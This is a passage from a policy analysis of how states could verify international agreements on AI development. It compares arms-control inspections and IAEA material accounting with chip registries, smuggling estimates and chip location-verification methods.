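If outside monitoring is too weak, the deal needs inspections, and these may violate the second requirement by showing the monitoring state enough of the other's weaknesses that it does better by breaking the deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the negotiations between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only inspections could tell civilian production from military. Britain opposed inspections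 partly because they would have revealed how depleted its military stocks were.

Iraq is the most troubling of their cases. It had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s, yet it obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Refusing an inspection can therefore be weak evidence of cheating, which matters for any AI agreement that would treat a refusal as a violation.

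Outside observers can notice a large data centre about as easily as a shipyard building a battleship, but they would find the activity inside as hard to interpret as work in an aircraft factory.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments also have to decide how much access is enough. In early 1963, by Daley's account, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not then reliably distinguish every underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some doubtful events. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They did not resolve these differences, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

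The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose a country had 20 doubtful events a year, four of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random but always recognised a test when they visited one. Three inspections would have a 51 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have an 85 percent chance. No calculation can show whether a 51 percent chance would deter cheating, or whether an 85 percent chance is worth the extra opportunities for spying. Daley describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

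This dispute later became less important as seismologists learned to resolve more of the doubtful events from abroad. Progress in monitoring AI from abroad has helped much less, so negotiators would probably have to settle the equivalent question by bargaining over access.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley goes further than Coe and Vaynman and argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. A host that fears exposure restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain that the host is complying. Better analysis can recover some of that certainty, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data. Successive reports of chip use, for example, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The host then restricts access further, because a rival could store the records and learn more from them in ten years.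 Domestic opponents of the agreement cite the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

The argument gives a mechanism but no measure of its strength. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is also a good counterexample. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed a permanent American presence outside one Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. About thirty inspectors lived there for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. In this case, a better instrument reduced the risks of both cheating and spying.

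Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability. Evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the host should be able to confirm what the verifier collected and kept. He considers it a conjecture that this can work against a determined state. Filtering was easier for missiles because a simple physical measurement could identify the banned type, whereas the best evidence of a training run's size is in the records that developers most want to protect.

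### The case for optimism

Baker replies that states have managed comparable secrecy problems before. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, information at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Hosts examined inspectors' equipment, escorted the inspectors and covered missile warheads. An IAEA report found no substantiated case of the agency improperly disclosing safeguards information, although it had handled a great deal of it since 1970. Baker also expects the inspections themselves to cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, if they cover only large AI development in data centres.

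Two later works share some of this optimism. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, given special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that developers could use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Developers would then have to disclose far less to be verified. But they would still have to produce the proof, and a proof about one training run does not show that the developer ran no others.

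The historical argument also has a selection effect. Baker studies verification systems that states adopted, where secrecy proved manageable. Coe and Vaynman include negotiations that failed, and they conclude that agreements with inspections are rare. The two findings are compatible, since states can solve the secrecy problem but usually have not. Baker's optimism depends on preparation, and he notes that governments currently treat AI security as a lower priority than nuclear weapons, so they are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks.

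Preparing for verification has some political support. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. A notification system is much less demanding than verification because each government decides what to disclose.

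### When a host withdraws

Nuclear safeguards show that inspectors with negotiated access can work to a defined detection threshold. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared facilities. Its threshold for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what it thinks a state needs for one weapon. But that probability applies only where inspectors can go. Baker recounts that the agency, working under the same type of agreement, missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria.

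Hosts can also end the access they have granted. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and inspectors could no longer account for its plutonium. When it began testing nuclear devices three years later, seismic stations abroad still recorded the explosions.

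Chips could in theory enforce an agreement even after the host government had left it. Under some proposals, they would slow down unless the verifier regularly renewed a digital licence, so the government would need the verifier's approval to keep using them at full speed. But the government would have physical possession of the chips and a strong incentive to bypass the licence check, and no tamper-proofing yet exists that could withstand such an attack. States may also refuse to depend on chips that a rival can disable.

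Without such a lock, an AI detection threshold lasts only as long as the host consents. A government with 97,000 H100s could send the inspectors home and complete the reference run 30 days later. The withdrawal of consent would warn other governments, which could respond with sanctions or by abandoning their own limits. They would still have satellites, spies, informants and perhaps grid sensors, but no one can state the smallest training run, in FLOP, that any of these would detect with 90 percent probability.

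## Counting chips instead of detecting training runs

In the main alternative to the seismic model, governments would keep account of the hardware that large training runs need, much as nuclear safeguards keep account of uranium and plutonium, instead of trying to detect each run. Expelling inspectors would not give a government more chips. If other governments knew how many it had, they could still calculate the most computing it could do in the following months.

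### How inspectors account for plutonium

Under the nonproliferation treaties, states without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. IAEA inspectors check the declarations by measuring material on site and by using seals and cameras. For each accounting period they calculate

unexplained difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

With perfect measurements and no theft, the result would be zero. In practice, plutonium moves through a plant as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the equipment, and every measurement has some error. So inspectors must decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, and for plutonium the quantity that matters is 8 kilograms.

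Suppose inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting that 8 kilograms are missing, and accept a false alarm in 5 percent of balances where nothing is missing. The standard error of the balance can then be no more than 8 / 3.3, or about 2.4 kilograms. If that error were 1 percent of the material handled, the plant could handle only about 240 kilograms between balances. A plant that handled more would need better instruments, more frequent balances, or more reliance on seals and cameras.

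Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. Very small amounts reportedly went missing in Yugoslavia and South Korea. The serious violations happened at undeclared sites, and accounting was little help in finding them. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries, and in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) it learned of the sites mainly from intelligence agencies.

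### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly and identify each one by serial number. They also come from very few places, whereas uranium mines and nuclear plants are much more widely spread. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processors to memory. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print their finest circuits.

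Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include production tracking, and only three include factory inspections.

Baker describes how such accounts could work, mostly using methods with nuclear precedents:

1. Instruments on chip-making machines record output, and inspectors compare it with the factory's purchases of materials.
2. Monitors at the factory's perimeter look for undeclared shipments.
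3. Each chip has a unique identifier, and its owner reports where it is.
4. Inspectors visit a data centre, choose identifiers at random from its declared list, and ask to see those chips.
5. Inspectors watch the destruction of chips that owners retire.

The fourth step could require surprisingly few checks. If a worldwide register listed 20 million chips and 8,000 had secretly left their declared locations, checking about 5,800 at random would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Ordinary bookkeeping errors would make the results harder to interpret. The sample would contain about two diverted chips on average, but if one record in a thousand was wrong because someone had moved or scrapped a chip without reporting it, the sample would also contain about six innocent discrepancies. Inspectors would have to investigate all eight.

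Random checks also cannot find a chip that was never on the register, and no such register exists for the chips already sold.

### A million chips without a known owner

The best public substitute for a register is Epoch AI's research on who owns the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

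If each of the million chips is equivalent to one H100 and runs at 40 percent utilisation, their combined speed is

1 million × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second,

and they could complete the reference run in about 2.9 days.

In an accounting system, this unexplained remainder does the job of a detection threshold. If inspectors could confirm that no registered chip was taking part in a forbidden run, the largest run anyone could still carry out would be

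unaccounted chips × 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP per day × days.

| Chips unaccounted for | Share of 20.2 million | Time to complete the reference run | Largest possible run in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 percent | 2.9 days | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 percent | 29 days | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 8,000 | 0.04 percent | 1 year | 10^26 |

The bound is cautious because it assumes that one government has all the missing chips. A million H100s would also draw about a gigawatt of power, so their owner would have to spread them over many sites to hide them from satellites.

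In other ways the figure is too generous. It has no stated probability, because it reflects a judgment about how many more chips researchers could trace. The total of 20.2 million is also an estimate, and its error may be as large as the number of chips unaccounted for.

Knowing who bought a chip is also a weaker check than visiting the site where it is kept, as nuclear inspectors would. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, although it had looked only for large sites and has added more since. Most owners could immediately report where their chips are, so an agreement that required them to do so would probably greatly reduce the number of unlocated chips in its first months.

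### Shrinking the remainder

The owners an agreement would most need to cover are the least likely to declare their chips. Investigators would need sales records, building permits, informants and intelligence to find the undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this search would have to happen only once, when the agreement began, if every new chip went from the factory to a monitored site. The hidden stock could then only shrink.

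Waiting for hidden chips to wear out would take a long time. If a tenth of them failed each year, a stock of a million would take 46 years to fall to 8,000, and even if a third failed each year, it would take 12 years.

The system would also have to track nearly every new chip. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, manufacturers would add about 32 million H100-equivalents in the year after the 20.2 million figure. Losing 1 percent of them would leave 320,000 missing. To keep the year's losses below 8,000, the system could lose no more than one chip in 4,000. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production as a fallback, which they consider feasible because so few plants are involved. But they assess only technical feasibility, and the commercial objections to closing those plants would be enormous.

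### How many chips smugglers have moved

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling past those controls gives some idea of how many chips are diverted now. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2 percent of the 20.2 million total, or roughly 90 times the loss rate of one in 4,000. If each matched an H100, they could complete the reference run in under a week.

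The estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that nobody knows whether 50 or 90 percent of the trade remains hidden. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if 50 percent is hidden, and ten times if 90 percent is.

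A chip is hard to follow because its designer often does not sell it directly to the final user. It may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, usually outside the United States. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies that wanted certainty used to have employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination, which is too expensive for millions of chips. American officials have tried a cheaper method, secretly putting tracking devices in selected shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's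 Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

This smuggling happened without a registry or routine location checks, so it does not show how many chips would escape a system that had both. China could also declare smuggled chips under an agreement, so they would not necessarily stay hidden. But it might hesitate to declare chips that its companies had bought in violation of American law.

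### Chip-location technology and rules in late 2026

CSET's researchers compared five ways of checking where an exported chip is: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, ping-based verification, met all four criteria.

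In ping-based verification, trusted servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be no more than about 100 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the area. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that a software-only version is feasible and fairly cheap, and would work better with a central chip registry. The chip uses a secret key to prove that the reply is its own, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes protecting that key as the main security problem.

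CSET also simulated more than ten million scenarios. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, although Tavenner's interview describes inspections as a useful follow-up.

The United States had not made location checks compulsory by mid-November 2026. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require them for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several, including pings and periodic inspections. Rehman objects that periodic inspections may be predictable, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. In November the Act was part of negotiations over the annual defence bill, with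 a final text expected in December.

The industry has given mixed accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

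On 30 November Nvidia announced stricter export-control measures of its own. It will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips so far and that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. 100,000 is about half a percent of the 20.2 million. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations and not on the H100. Ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they often cannot distinguish neighbouring data centres.

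Another new rule covers who uses chips as well as where they are. Since 19 November, data centres abroad have needed an American licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. American export rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which could perform just under 10^25 FLOP in a year.

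These measures serve American export policy. They would give the US government better information about chips in other countries, but they would not help a foreign government count the chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing capacity is.

### Why some researchers prefer to track chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives three reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. One is that a forbidden run might use many scattered clusters of about 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw too little power to stand out, about 6 megawatts, or as much as 5,500 American homes.

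Chips are also closer than data centres to what an agreement would restrict. More than 80 percent of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time at irrelevant ones. Some of those would house classified government networks, and states would resist visits that did nothing to verify the agreement.

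The last reason for counting chips is that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories to monitor. The report also recommends watching data-centre construction. It says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, whereas remote checks need chips with better protection against tampering.

Baker reaches a similar view from the history of nuclear agreements. States have already accepted declarations, serial numbers, cameras and random checks for nuclear material and missiles, so accounting for chips would have political precedent. Baker describes chip accounting as helpful but insufficient for verifying an AI agreement.

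The argument is persuasive as a comparison with remote sensing, because investigators can reduce an unexplained remainder by tracing more chips and can say how large a run it would still allow. But a remainder of a million chips would allow a run about 25 times larger than the largest known one. Investigators would have to account for more than 99 percent of those chips to rule out the year-long reference run.

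### What a chip count leaves out

Confirming that plutonium is in a sealed, declared store largely confirms that it is not in a bomb, but a chip can take part in a forbidden training run without leaving its declared rack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same either way. A perfect register would rule out hidden clusters, but verifiers would still need inspections, training transcripts or power meters to establish what the registered chips were doing.

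The number of chips allowed to go unaccounted for would also have to shrink as fast as algorithms improved, whereas inspectors have used the same 8-kilogram figure for plutonium for decades.

Chips missing from the accounts are also harder to find than nuclear material. As Baker notes, uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI chips have no obvious equivalent.

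Most schemes leave out consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming chips and ordinary processors from their analysis. If a gaming chip had a tenth of an H100's speed, the year-long reference run would take 80,000 gaming chips, plus more to make up for the slow connections between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says informants or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone assembling that many. It also warns that if large groups of gaming chips did become useful for training, monitoring them would intrude on the privacy of ordinary owners.

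Supply-chain tracking also works best against a country that imports its chips. Taiwanese and American records could show roughly how many chips a buyer had received, even if the buyer lied or refused to say. But China now equips some large data centres with its own chips, and outsiders would have to start counting those inside Chinese factories, with the Chinese government's permission.
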